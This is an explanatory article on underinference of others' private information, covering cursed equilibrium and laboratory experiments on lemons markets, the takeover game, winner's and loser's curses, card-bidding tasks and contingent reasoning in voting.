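# Underinference of other people's private information: experiments on bargaining, auctions, social learning and voting

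## What another person's choice reveals, and how neglecting it is measured

Underinference is the error of changing one's belief less than the evidence in another person's action warrants. Someone who sells a house, bids for drilling rights or votes to convict usually acts on private information, meaning knowledge or evidence that others lack. The action is therefore evidence for anyone who sees it, and for anyone who can work out in advance under what circumstances the person would take it. Since the 1980s economists have studied this error in laboratory experiments. They control who knows what, calculate the choice that the available evidence supports, and compare it with the choice people make. In many of these experiments people lose money because they buy from sellers who have good reason to sell, or outbid rivals who have good reason to hold back.

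### Evidence from an urn

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns. The red urn holds seven red balls and three blue, and the blue urn holds three red and seven blue. Ann, who does not know which urn was chosen, draws one ball from it, looks at it in private and puts it back. Her ball is a signal, meaning private evidence about an unknown quantity.

After she sees a red ball, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the red urn at 0.7. This is the probability of that urn before the draw (0.5) times the chance of drawing a red ball from it (0.7), divided by the overall chance of a red ball (0.5, since the two urns mirror each other). In odds, which are often quicker to use, she starts at 1:1, multiplies by 7:3, and ends at 7:3 for the red urn.

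Ann now announces a guess and wins a prize if it is right. Her best guess is the colour of her ball. Bob has drawn nothing, but if he hears "red" and trusts Ann to guess sensibly, he learns as much as he would from seeing her ball, and he too should raise the probability he gives red from 50 to 70 percent. If Bob has drawn a blue ball, the two signals cancel and he should be back at 50 percent.

How much Bob learns depends on how closely Ann's guesses follow the balls she draws. Suppose she names the colour she saw four times in five and the other colour otherwise. She then says "red" with probability 0.62 if the urn is red (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) and 0.38 if it is blue, so after hearing "red" Bob should be only 62 percent confident that the urn is red. If she says "red" whatever she draws, he should not change his estimate. An action is evidence for a fact to the extent that it is more likely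 when the fact is true than when it is false.

### A car that only some owners would sell

The same reasoning applies when the other person wants something from the deal. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) illustrates this with a variant of George Akerlof's model of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. The price is fixed at $1,000. A lemon is worth nothing to either side, while a good car is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and only the seller knows which it is. The buyer and seller announce at the same time whether they want to trade, and the car is sold only if both say yes.

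The buyer should refuse to pay 1,000. The owner of a good car values it at 2,000 and will not sell at that price, but the owner of a lemon will. The buyer's "yes" therefore leads to a sale only when the car is a lemon, which is worth nothing to her. A hasty buyer overlooks this and accepts because the car's two possible values to her, 0 and 3,000, average 1,500, which is more than the price.

Adverse selection occurs when the better-informed side agrees to a deal mainly when the deal is bad for the other side. A buyer who overlooks this suffers a winner's curse. She loses money on average when she wins or trades, because winning or trading is a sign that the value is lower than she assumed.

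Eyster and Rabin describe buyers between these two extremes with a number, χ (the Greek letter chi), which they call the degree of cursedness. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the weight a person puts on the false idea that others' actions are unrelated to their information. A buyer cursed to degree χ knows that sellers agree half the time. With weight 1 − χ she recognises that only lemon owners agree. With weight χ she acts as if a seller of either kind agreed with probability one half, in which case a car that she manages to buy is as likely to be good as any other. Her probability that a purchased car is good comes to

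(1 − χ) × 0 + χ × ½ = χ/2,

and at 3,000 for a good car she values the purchase at 1,500χ. That exceeds the price of 1,000 when χ is above 2/3. A fully cursed buyer, with χ = 1, expects to gain 500 from each purchase, or 250 from each "yes", since half of the sellers decline. In truth she loses 1,000 from each purchase and 500 from each "yes".

### Cursed equilibrium

The general model needs two terms from game theory. A player's type is the private information that the player holds (the seller above has two possible types, lemon owner and good-car owner), and a strategy states how likely each type is to take each action. In the standard equilibrium, known in full as Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given correct beliefs about how the others' actions depend on their types. Write p(t) for the probability that the others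 are of type t, given what the player knows, and σ(a | t) for the chance that type t takes action a. The player picks her own action x to maximise

Σ p(t) × σ(a | t) × u(x, a, t),

summed over all t and a, where u is her payoff.

Cursed equilibrium changes one term. Let σ̄(a) be the average chance of action a across types, each type weighted by its probability. In place of σ(a | t), the player uses

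χ × σ̄(a) + (1 − χ) × σ(a | t).

Averaged over types, this expression equals σ̄(a) for any χ, so a cursed player still correctly predicts how often others take each action and errs only about which types take it.

Turning the expression round gives the player's belief about the others' type once she takes their action into account:

probability of t after a = p(t) × [(1 − χ) × σ(a | t) / σ̄(a) + χ].

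At χ = 0 the bracket reduces to σ(a | t) / σ̄(a) and the formula is Bayes' rule. At χ = 1 the bracket equals 1, and the action doesn't change the player's belief. In the car example, the prior probability of a good car is ½ and the owner of a good car sells with probability 0, so the belief that a car for sale is good is ½ × χ, as before. In the urn game, when Ann always names the colour she saw, Bob's belief in the red urn after hearing "red" is 0.7 − 0.2χ. If Bob is half-cursed (χ = ½), his belief is 60 percent, compared with 70 percent under Bayes' rule.

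The model also implies that cursedness does no harm in some situations. If every type takes the same action, then σ(a | t) equals σ̄(a), the bracket is 1 for every χ, and the cursed player is right to learn nothing from the action. Eyster and Rabin also prove that cursed and standard equilibria coincide whenever no player could learn anything about her own payoff from the others' information. Consider a bidder who knows exactly what a painting is worth to her. She needs to know only how often rivals bid above a given sum, which a cursed bidder does know. Whether the high bids come from rich collectors or sentimental ones makes no difference to her. A bidder for drilling rights, however, needs to consider what rivals know, because a rival's geological survey is evidence about the oil she would be buying. Experimenters can use this contrast as a check, because errors that persist when others'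 information is irrelevant to a player's payoff must have a source other than cursedness.

In principle, χ can be calculated from a person's choices. If the price of the car varies between 0 and 2,000, lemon owners always sell and good-car owners never do. The highest price a buyer will accept, divided by 1,500, is then her χ, provided nothing else distorts her choice; a buyer who would go up to 600 has a χ of 0.4. For bids and votes, researchers look for the χ whose predictions are closest to what subjects did. Eyster and Rabin report that any value between 0 and 0.6 fits all the data they analyse better than 0 does, except in one condition of one experiment. This is good evidence of the direction in which people err, but much weaker evidence that χ is a stable trait, because the best-fitting value varies between experiments and between people. Eyster and Rabin propose a harder test, in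 which a single value for each person would have to explain that person's behaviour in different games.

The model assumes that a player knows precisely how often others sell, bid or vote but doesn't notice that she keeps losing money, which seems implausible. Eyster and Rabin suggest that newcomers to an auction might see the record of past bids, but not what past bidders knew or what the winners' purchases turned out to be worth. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, find this defence persuasive only for experienced players. They point out that many of the decisions cursedness is supposed to explain are made only once, such as selling a company or choosing whether to settle a lawsuit or go to trial. They therefore keep the error of inference but drop the requirement that players forecast others' behaviour correctly.

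They also do not treat χ as something people literally believe. Few buyers, if asked, would say that owners of good and bad cars are equally keen to sell at 1,000. Cohen and Li cite an experiment by Nagel, Niederle and Vespa in which subjects bid against computers that copied the subjects' own past bids. Its results count against the literal reading. The safer interpretation is that people fail to connect others' choices with their private information, though they would not deny the connection if asked.

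### Actions seen and actions imagined

In the car example, the buyer has to decide before the seller agrees, so she must imagine the agreement and work out what it would mean. This is the hypothetical case. In the observed case, the seller first says "I'll take 1,000" and the buyer then replies. She should still refuse, for the same reason, but now she has seen that the seller is willing to sell at that price.

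Many economic and political decisions call for contingent thinking, which means working out what would be true if some event happened, before knowing whether it will. A bidder in a sealed auction should ask what would be true if her bid won, and an investor with a standing order to buy should ask what would be true if the price fell far enough to trigger it. A committee member should ask what would be true if her vote were pivotal, meaning that it would change the group's decision given the other votes.

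Cursed equilibrium makes the same prediction whether people have seen another person's action or only imagine it. Eyster and Rabin thought this unrealistic and conjectured that people neglect the meaning of actions more when they have not seen them. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, built that conjecture into a model whose players learn from events they observe but neglect what they could learn from events they only imagine.

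Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe a voting problem in which a jar holds seven red balls and three blue, and a computer draws one. A committee made up of the subject and two other computers must name the ball's colour by majority vote. The subject knows that one of these computers always votes red and the other votes for the true colour. Her vote matters only if they disagree, which happens only if the ball is blue, so she should vote blue even though the ball is more likely to be red. In an experiment by Esponda and Vespa, about 15 percent of subjects voted blue. The share rose to 54 percent when the instructions stated that a subject's vote would count only if the computers disagreed, although this gave subjects no new information about the ball drawn.

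People also do better when they can see the others' actions. In an earlier version of the voting problem, which Cohen and Li review, 22 percent of subjects voted in line with the correct reasoning when everyone voted at once, compared with 76 percent when they saw the computers' votes first. Cohen and Li report a similar gap in an asset-trading experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker. Among trades where ignoring the information in the price would lead to the wrong choice, 37 percent matched that choice when traders had to place orders before seeing the price, compared with 19 percent when they saw it first.

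So the error shrinks when people can see the other person's action, but some of it remains. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments in which people guess after seeing others' guesses. By his estimate, the average player goes against her own signal only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2:1, although she would earn more on average by doing so whenever they exceed 1:1. For example, suppose two people each draw a ball and guess "red" without hearing one another, and your own ball is blue. One red ball cancels your blue one, which leaves the other as evidence for red. With seven-to-three urns, the odds against your ball are 7:3, just over the threshold, and the average player would follow the others. With six-to-four urns, they are 3:2, and she would stick with her own ball and earn less on average.

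The gap between the two cases could have two explanations. In the hypothetical case, people might fail to connect unseen actions with information, as in the cursed model, or they might understand the connection but never think to consider the one situation in which their choice matters. *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse* (Louis, 2025) uses a game to separate these explanations. A barrel holds either ten good apples or a mixture of good and bad. Two players each examine one apple and put it back, and each then accepts or rejects the barrel. The first player has priority, so the second can get the barrel only if the first rejects it. In the experiment, a computer played first and rejected only after drawing a bad apple. A rejection therefore proves that the barrel is mixed, so the second player should always reject.

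About a third of the subjects rejected once they had seen the first player's choice, but followed their own apple when both players chose at once. The rest behaved the same way in both formats; half of them always made the error and half never did. Louis then let subjects pay to see the first player's choice, and varied how much that player knew. From their decisions he concludes that the third whose behavior differed between formats could draw inferences even from choices they had not seen, but were not in the habit of thinking through the relevant situation. When he fitted statistical models of reasoning to the same data, the models classified most subjects as cursed and between a quarter and a third as having only the problem with contingent thinking. Both types seem to exist, but their estimated shares depend on the method used.

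### Other causes that look the same

People can buy a lemon or ignore someone else's good guess for reasons other than underinference. *Errors in strategic reasoning* (Eyster, 2019) covers underinference along with mistaken predictions of others' actions and failures to choose the best response. An experiment has to distinguish these errors before a high χ is good evidence of underinference.

The buyer may have forecast sellers' behaviour wrongly. If she expects owners of good cars to be short of cash and to sell at 1,000, buying makes sense given that mistaken belief. A player may also have good reason to doubt another person's competence. If Ann misreads one ball in five, Bob is right to stop at 62 percent, and a researcher who assumed flawless guessing would count his caution as an error. Replacing the other person with a computer that follows an announced rule removes both possibilities.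 Weizsäcker's method addresses the second by calculating which choice would have earned the most given how the earlier players actually behaved, including their mistakes.

Overconfidence in one's own signal is harder to distinguish from neglect of other people's information. Bob may weigh Ann's guess correctly and still stay too close to his own view because he thinks his ball is better evidence than hers. Eyster and Rabin reply that the car buyer has no signal to be overconfident about, and that people who draw balls from an urn have little reason to think their own ball is more informative than anyone else's.

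People make some random errors in every experiment, and when the best choice is to offer nothing, every error looks like overpaying. Researchers can allow for this with the quantal response model, in which people make random errors but make costlier ones less often. Eyster and Rabin regard this model as a complement to their own account, cursedness, but doubt that it could produce the particular pattern of mistakes that cursedness predicts.

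Finally, some people may enjoy winning or taking risks enough to pay for it. In the car example, a buyer who understands the situation cannot be buying out of a taste for risk, because any car she succeeds in buying is certain to be worthless, but she could still be buying out of a taste for winning. In games where a purchase sometimes turns out well, such as bidding for a company of unknown value, a buyer who likes risk might knowingly make the same offer that another buyer makes by mistake, so experimenters have to measure attitudes to risk separately.

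## Offers to a seller who knows the value

The buyer of the used car could only accept or reject a fixed price. In *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) studied buyers who name the price themselves. Most people get the answer to their exercise, known as Acquiring a Company or the takeover game, wrong, although it takes only a few lines of arithmetic to work out.

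### The takeover game

The subject plays the head of a firm that wants to buy another company, whose value depends on an oil exploration project. A share is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the present owners, and it is worth 50 percent more to the buying firm. The buyer makes a single offer before learning the project's outcome. The seller already knows the outcome and accepts any offer that at least equals the company's value to her.

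Suppose the buyer offers 60. The seller accepts if the company is worth 60 or less to her, which happens 60 percent of the time. When she accepts, the company is worth between 0 and 60 to her, or 30 on average, and therefore 45 on average to the buyer. The buyer loses 15 on average per purchase, so the expected loss from the offer is 60 percent of 15, or 9.

The same steps work for any offer b up to 100. The seller accepts with probability b/100, the companies she sells are worth b/2 to her on average, and they are worth 3b/4 to the buyer. The buyer loses b/4 on an average purchase, and her expected loss from the offer is

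(b/100) × (b/4) = b²/400.

Sellers always accept offers above 100, but the average company is worth only 75 to the buyer. Every positive offer therefore loses money on average, and the best offer is zero.

The company is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so some price would always suit both, but adverse selection prevents the deal. The buyer gets the less valuable companies, where a 50 percent premium adds the least. In another version of the game, Samuelson and Bazerman made the company worth a flat $30 more to the buyer. An offer of $30 then buys companies worth an average of $15 to the seller and $45 to the buyer. Since the seller accepts 30 percent of the time, the buyer's expected profit is $4.50. Any offer below $60 is profitable on average in that version.

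In the main version, a buyer who overpays can still increase the two parties' combined gain. When she offers 60, on average she loses 9 and the seller gains 18, so together they are 9 better off than if she had made no offer. Samuelson and Bazerman found that their subjects reached more agreements than careful bargainers would have, at the buyers' expense.

### What buyers offered and why

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports results for 123 subjects who played without money at stake and 66 who played for money. In both groups more than 90 percent made a positive offer, and a majority offered between 50 and 75. Offers were slightly lower when subjects played for money. An offer of 50 loses 6.25 on average, and an offer of 75 loses about 14.

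In some experiments subjects also wrote down their reasoning. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, paraphrase a typical answer: the company is worth 50 on average to the seller and therefore 75 to the buyer, "so if I offer (say) 65, we both make handsome profits". But only the seller can expect a profit at that price, because she sells only companies worth 65 or less to her. Those companies are worth 32.50 on average to her and 48.75 to the buyer.

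Samuelson and Bazerman attribute these offers to buyers acting as if the seller knew no more than they do. A seller who was equally uninformed would value her company at 50 and accept anything above that, so any price between 50 and 75 would leave both sides better off. Most offers fell in that range, even though the instructions stated that the seller would know the result of the drilling. Samuelson and Bazerman suggest that people make this assumption to simplify a hard problem. They found a similar lapse among informed sellers, who did not take full advantage of what they knew when they named the price.

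A buyer could also make these offers knowingly, because they like gambling or acquiring companies. The basic game cannot rule this out, because a buyer in it cannot offer too little.

### Twenty rounds of feedback

In *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) tested whether people learn to avoid this mistake with experience. Subjects played 20 times and saw their earnings after each round. According to Eyster and Rabin, the average offer fell only from 57 to 55.

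Thaler describes an early version of the study, in which 69 MBA students at Northwestern University played for money. After each round the computer showed the company's true value, whether the seller had accepted, and how much the buyer had made or lost. Five students learned to offer a dollar or less, starting in round eight on average. Thaler saw no sign of learning among the other 64, and the average offer rose slightly in the last few rounds.

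This is partly because, as Charness and Levin point out, a third of purchases are profitable whatever the offer, so a buyer who loses money can easily put it down to bad luck. For example, a buyer who offers 60 makes a profit when the company is worth between 40 and 60 to the seller. In 100 rounds, she can expect about 40 refusals, 40 purchases at a loss and 20 at a profit.

Refusals may also mislead the buyer. A company whose seller turns down 60 is worth 80 on average to the seller and 120 to the buyer. On the screen it looks like a bargain she missed by offering too little, although no seller would have accepted 60 for it.

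A buyer also can't easily find the right offer by trial and error. Charness and Levin compare an offer of 59 with an offer of 60 when values are whole dollars. If the company is worth exactly 60, the extra dollar secures a purchase that earns the buyer 30. In the 60 cases where it is worth less, she would have bought it anyway and the extra dollar is wasted. The higher offer is therefore worse on average, but nobody could see this from a handful of results. Even cutting the offer from 60 to 50 saves only 2.75 a round on average, and single rounds vary so much that someone who tried each offer ten times would find the higher one ahead more than one time in three. The savings also shrink as offers fall, and going from 20 to 10 saves only 0.75 a round.

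Someone who works out what a seller's acceptance implies about the value doesn't need any of these data. That may be why the five successful students cut their offers nearly to zero while the whole group's average offer barely changed.

### More help, and more heads

Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015), in *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, reviewed nine studies of the takeover game and found none in which the error disappeared with a reasonable amount of practice and feedback. It persisted even when experimenters paid for good performance, gave hints, appealed to subjects' intellectual reputation or recruited unusually analytical people.

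Casari and colleagues then asked whether groups would do better, since one member who spots the trap can explain it to the others. A computer played the seller, and the instructions explained the rule it followed. In the easy version, the company could be worth 38, 60, 90, 130 or 240. The best offer was 60, which bought the company if it was worth 38 or 60 and earned 5.4 on average. In the hard version, the value could be any whole number from 21 to 120, the best offer was 42, and any offer above 63 lost money on average. Because the best offer was positive in both versions, boredom with offering zero could not explain the mistakes.

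Everyone played six rounds alone. Some then played 20 more rounds alone, while others formed groups of three. Each group member proposed an offer, and the three discussed the proposals in an online chat for up to two minutes. They had to agree on a single offer or earn nothing. After every round, the subjects saw the company's value, even if they had not bought it.

People who played alone did not improve significantly. In the easy version, they made the best offer about 35 percent of the time both at the start and at the end. In the hard version, 70 percent of their offers were loss-making at the start and 68 percent in the last eight rounds.

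Groups improved in the easy version. Their members had made the best offer 31 percent of the time when alone, and the groups made it 52 percent of the time in the last eight rounds. Most of this gain came as soon as they began to decide together. In the hard version, the share of offers close to the best one fell from 22 percent when members decided alone to 7 percent in the groups' first six rounds. It recovered with practice, but only to 18 percent.

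Casari and colleagues recorded each member's proposal, so they could trace the reason. When members disagreed, the group usually settled on the middle proposal, whether or not someone had proposed a better one. This helps when most members are roughly right but hurts when most are wrong. If a single member with the right answer had always prevailed, groups would have made a good offer about 66 percent of the time in the easy version and 53 percent in the hard one. They actually did so 51 and 13 percent of the time. The hard version had only ten groups, so its exact figures are uncertain, but the shortfall is large. People who understood the problem often failed to persuade the others, even with two minutes of discussion in every round.

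### Offers higher than full cursedness predicts

Eyster and Rabin's model accounts for positive offers, but the offers that people make are too high for it. A fully cursed buyer knows that an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100. She also thinks that the company she buys will be worth as much as any other, which is 75 on average. She therefore expects to earn

(b/100) × (75 − b),

which is greatest at b = 37.5, halfway between 0 and 75. She expects to gain about 14 from this offer and in fact loses about 3.50.

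A partly cursed buyer's best offer is 150χ/(1 + 3χ), or 30 at χ = ½. No value of χ produces an offer above 37.5, yet most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects offered at least 50, and the average offer in the study by Ball and colleagues never fell far below 55. In the hard version of the task that Casari and colleagues used, a fully cursed buyer would offer 63.75, and roughly 70 percent of the offers by people playing alone were also higher than predicted.

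The written explanations suggest where the model goes wrong. A cursed buyer misjudges what she will get, but she still weighs a lower price against a lower chance of buying, which lowers her offer to 37.5. The subject who offers 65 because the company is worth 50 to its owner seems to assume the owner will agree, without weighing price against the chance of buying. Eyster and Rabin accept that something besides cursedness must affect offers in this game.

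### When the same error makes offers too low

For a sharper test, Charles Holt and Roger Sherman (1994), in *The Loser's Curse*, kept the 50 percent premium but varied the range of possible values. A buyer who ignores what the seller's acceptance implies about the value should offer too much in one treatment, too little in another and the right amount in a third. A computer played the seller, following a known rule.

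Let the value to the seller lie anywhere between X and X + R, with every value equally likely. The seller accepts an offer of b with probability (b − X)/R. The companies sold are worth (X + b)/2 on average to her and 1.5 times that to the buyer, so the buyer gains (3X − b)/4 on an average purchase. Her expected gain from the offer is

(b − X)/R × (3X − b)/4.

This is zero at b = X and b = 3X, and greatest halfway between, at b = 2X. A fully cursed buyer uses the average value of all companies instead of the average value of those sold, so she offers 1.25X + 0.375R.

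The cursed offer minus the correct one is 0.375 × (R − 2X), so a cursed buyer offers too much when the width of the range of values (R) is more than twice the lowest value (X), and too little when it is less than twice. A higher offer costs more, succeeds more often and brings in better companies. The cursed buyer overlooks the improvement in quality, which lowers her offer. She also overrates the companies she would get at a low price, which raises it.

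Eyster and Rabin and Cohen and Li both set the results against these predictions. Amounts are in dollars.

| Treatment | Value to seller | Standard prediction | Fully cursed prediction | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Loser's curse | 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| No curse | 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

In the loser's-curse treatment, a buyer who offers 1.00 is certain to get the company, which is worth 1.125 to her on average. If she offers 0.81 instead, she loses the sales of the best companies, and the average value of the rest is lower. A buyer who overlooks this may see the lower offer as a way to save 19 cents on the same company while losing a few sales. Buyers in this treatment passed up good deals, which is why Holt and Sherman gave it that name.

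In the winner's-curse treatment, an offer of 3.78 is too high but still earns money on average, because only offers above 4.50 lose money on average. Thaler counts this milder case, in which the winner gets less than she expected, as a second form of the winner's curse.

The best offer earns 12.5 cents on average in all three treatments, and the fully cursed offer earns 10.7 cents in both treatments where it is mistaken. Buyers therefore had the same financial incentive to avoid the mistake in each of those two treatments.

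A taste for trading cannot explain this pattern. Someone who enjoys acquiring companies would pay extra in every treatment and would not offer 0.74 when 1.00 guarantees a purchase. Attitudes to risk cannot explain it either. A buyer who dislikes risk would offer less than the standard prediction in all three treatments, and one who likes risk would not offer less in any of them. Wrong beliefs about the seller are also an unlikely cause, since buyers knew the computer's rule.

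Cohen and Li also show that buyers need no experience of sellers' behaviour to arrive at the fully cursed offers. The seller's only sensible policy is to accept any offer that at least equals the value, and a buyer can work this out before the first round.

The average offers are again further from the standard prediction than full cursedness allows, by 22 cents in one treatment and 7 cents in the other. A much cruder rule, offering the company's average value to the seller, fits them better. That value is 3.75 in the winner's-curse treatment, 0.75 in the loser's-curse treatment and 2.00 in the no-curse treatment, and the average offer is within three cents of it each time. Samuelson and Bazerman supposed that buyers act as if the seller were equally uninformed, and such buyers might well offer about that much. But confused buyers who picked numbers at random from the range might produce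 the same averages, because their offers would average out at its midpoint.

Random choice is unlikely to explain the offers in the original takeover game. If people picked at random between 0 and 100, only a quarter of offers would fall between 50 and 75, but most did. A habit of offering the average value is harder to dismiss, but people do not follow it everywhere. Casari and colleagues chose values that kept the correct offer away from the middle of the range. In their easy version the average value was 111.6, and every offer of 95 or more lost money on average. Only about a fifth of the offers by people playing alone were loss-making, and more than a third were exactly right. Many people evidently worked through the cases when there were five values to check, but they were more likely to go wrong when there were a hundred.

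## The same mistake when there is no seller

Buyers in the takeover game overpay even when the seller is a computer that follows an announced rule. They can hardly be misjudging a computer's motives, but they may still imagine a seller and fail to consider what she knows. Charness and Levin removed the seller to test whether the mistake has anything to do with other people.

### A hundred cards

Each subject saw 100 cards on a screen, numbered 0 to 99. The computer then turned the cards face down and shuffled them. The subject entered a bid, picked a card and saw its value. If the bid was at least as high as the value, the subject paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise nothing happened. The instructions did not mention a seller.

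The arithmetic is the same as in the takeover game, so every positive bid loses money on average and the best bid is zero. Low bids still buy only the worst cards, even though no seller chooses which cards to sell.

The subjects, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, typically played 30 rounds of this game and 30 of a simpler one, with their past results on the screen. They had $15 to bid with, and each unit of profit or loss was worth 10 cents. Charness and Levin paid them for one randomly chosen round in every ten.

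The average bid ranged from 29 to 39 across sessions. Subjects who played this game first, with brief instructions, bid zero only 8 percent of the time. The rate was 21 percent among those who had played the simpler game first and 26 percent among those who had fuller instructions, which took them through examples and asked what would happen if the card were worth 0, 22, 50 or 99. Subjects who played the simpler game first and had the fuller instructions bid zero 40 percent of the time.

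These averages are well below the 50 to 75 that buyers usually offer a seller, and close to the 37.5 that a fully cursed buyer would offer. Neither comparison is strong evidence. Charness and Levin had no group that faced a seller, so differences in pay, procedure or subjects could explain the lower bids. The averages also combine zeros with much higher bids, and without the zeros the average is roughly 41 to 49 in every session.

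Subjects learned little from their results. After failing to buy a card, they raised their next bid 30 percent of the time and lowered it 14 percent of the time. After a loss, they lowered their next bid 55 percent of the time and raised it 20 percent of the time. These changes roughly cancelled out, so bids drifted very little.

Someone who always bids zero has nothing to do for 30 rounds, and boredom alone might produce some positive bids. Charness and Levin therefore ran other sessions with cards worth 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and a fully cursed buyer would bid 62.5. Bids averaged 62.6 with brief instructions and 68.4 with fuller ones, so the fuller instructions did not help here. In both groups, more than 80 percent of bids were too high and only 2 or 3 percent were exactly 40. Random bids would also have been too high more often than too low, because 40 is near the bottom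 of the range, but they would have produced about 345 low bids in the group with fuller instructions, rather than the 163 that Charness and Levin counted.

However, the incentive to find the best bid was small. Bidding 68 instead of 40 cost about two units on average, or 20 cents in a round that counted for payment.

### Two possible values

In the simpler game the stakes were higher and the reasoning easier. Fifty cards were worth 0 and fifty were worth 99. A subject who bids 50 gets only the worthless cards, which a bid of 0 would also buy, and pays 50 for each. The only sensible bids to consider are therefore 0 and 99. Bidding 0 earns nothing. Bidding 99 buys whichever card the subject picks and is equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99, for an average loss of 24.75.

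A fully cursed buyer would get this right. She believes that any card she buys is worth 74.25 to her on average, whatever she bids. With a bid b below 99 she expects to buy half the time, so she expects to earn

½ × (74.25 − b),

which is greatest at b = 0. With a bid of 99 she is sure to buy and expects to lose 24.75. She is correct about that, because a bid that buys every card reveals nothing about the card it has bought. She bids zero, as a buyer who made no mistake would. A subject who bids 99 is therefore either making some other mistake or enjoying the gamble.

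The table shows how often subjects bid zero in both games. In the alternating sessions they switched between the games every 15 rounds.

| Instructions | When subjects played the game | Average bid, 100 values | Zero bids, 100 values | Zero bids, two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | First | 38.9 | 8% | 30% |
| Brief | Second | 35.9 | 21% | 33% |
| Brief | Alternating | 33.5 | 18% | 49% |
| Fuller | First | 35.2 | 26% | 38% |
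| Fuller | Second | 29.1 | 40% | 59% |

Subjects did better with two values, but about 45 percent of bids were still 99 or 100 with brief instructions, and 42 percent with fuller ones. Most people saw that bids between the two values were pointless. Bids with no possible justification fell from 17 percent in the first ten rounds to 4 percent in the last ten. But many subjects who had narrowed the choice to two bids chose the wrong one. Charness and Levin note that this partial insight was expensive. A bid of 99 in the two-value game loses almost 25 on average, whereas a naive bid of 68 in the hundred-card game loses about 12.

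Random error does not explain this pattern. A bid of 10 in the two-value game loses only 5 on average. If people made errors less often when the expected loss was larger, as the quantal response model assumes, small positive bids should have been more common than bids of 99. But only about 3 percent of bids were between 1 and 9.

Boredom does not fully explain the mistake either. When the two values were 20 and 119, a bid of 20 earned an average of 5, and a bid of 119 lost an average of 14.75. Subjects bid 20 only 49 percent of the time with brief instructions and 58 percent with fuller ones.

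In a version with four equally common values (0, 33, 66 and 99), subjects bid 99 only 7 percent of the time, although doing so again lost them 24.75 on average. They bid 33 in 23 percent of rounds, losing about 4 on average. Many people apparently wanted to bid enough to have a chance of getting a card worth something, and in the two-value game they had to bid 99 to have that chance.

### The same gambles on paper

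Perhaps the subjects who bid 99 understood the gamble and liked it. To check, Charness and Levin offered 86 other people the same outcomes as a single choice on paper. One group of 46 chose among four options:

- receive nothing for certain;
- a coin toss between nothing and losing $3.30;
- a coin toss between nothing and losing $6.60;
- a coin toss between gaining $4.95 and losing $9.90.

These are the results of bidding 0, 33, 66 and 99 in the two-value game. Thirty-nine people chose the option that was sure to pay nothing, and four chose the last gamble. The other 40 people saw the gambles matching card values of 20 and 119. Thirty of them chose the best option, and nine chose the gamble that matches a bid of 119.

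Overall, 80 percent chose correctly and 15 percent took the large gamble. A taste for gambling could therefore account for perhaps a third of the bids of 99. Even a third may be too high, because the people who chose on paper were risking $10 that the experimenters had just given them, and Charness and Levin suspect that fewer would have gambled with their own money. The comparison is imperfect because these people chose once, while the card players bid for many rounds. Still, the difference is large, and the main change in the task was that the paper listed each choice's possible outcomes, which bidders had to work out for themselves.

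### Is it still cursedness?

Charness and Levin conclude that the winner's curse arises because people do not recognise that a future event, such as a successful bid, matters to the decision they are making now. In their view, it does not come from mistaken beliefs about other people or from failing to consider how others think. Difficulty with Bayes' rule makes the problem worse. Consistent with this, subjects who did better on a short probability test also bid zero more often.

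They also reject an explanation based on the level-k model, in which people reason a fixed number of steps from a guess about how an unthinking player acts. If an unthinking seller is equally likely to accept any bid, the best response is to bid zero, whether there are two possible values or a hundred.

The formal model of cursed equilibrium cannot apply to the cards because it concerns the actions of other players. But Eyster and Rabin's original paper also suggested a looser reading, in which a player may have a good idea of what others might know and how they tend to behave without thinking "through the logic of the connection between the two". They did not mean that a player works out a rival's best strategy and then believes the rival has failed to find it. On this looser reading, a bidder can know that higher bids succeed more often and still never ask which cards a given bid would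 buy. Charness and Levin accept that their results are arguably consistent with this idea, though not with the formal model.

The looser reading fits the hundred-card game, where bidders overlook the link between a successful bid and a low value. It does not explain the bids of 99 in the two-value game, because a bid of 99 always succeeds, so there is no such link to overlook. Those bidders seem to have had trouble with the more basic task of weighing the good and bad results of a bid to decide whether to make it.

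### One uncertain firm or two certain ones

Buyers might have this trouble in the two-value game because they have to consider two values instead of one, or because they don't know which value is real. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, separated these possible causes by removing the uncertainty while keeping both values.

In the uncertain version, one firm is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120, and it is worth 50 percent more to the buyer. The buyer names a price and gets the firm if the price is at least its value. In the certain version, there are two firms, one worth 20 and one worth 120. The buyer again names a single price and buys every firm whose value is at or below it.

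With two firms, a price of 20 buys only the cheaper one and earns 10. A price of 120 buys both, losing 90 on the cheaper firm and gaining 60 on the more expensive one, for a total loss of 30. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version so that its averages would match these totals. In that version, a price of 20 earns either 20 or nothing, an average of 10, and a price of 120 either loses 180 or gains 120, an average loss of 30.

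About 370 people recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk played one version or the other without feedback. In the first 20 rounds the two values were far apart, and the lower one was the best price. In five further rounds they were close together, and the higher one was best. With values of 50 and 54, for example, a price of 50 buys one firm and earns 25, while a price of 54 buys both and earns 48. To count as maximising their payoff, subjects had to name the lower value in each of the last five of the 20 rounds and the higher value in all five later rounds, so people who always named the lower value, or always the higher one, did not qualify.

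In the uncertain version, 19.7 percent of subjects passed this test, compared with 41.5 percent in the certain version. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues call this advantage the "power of certainty".

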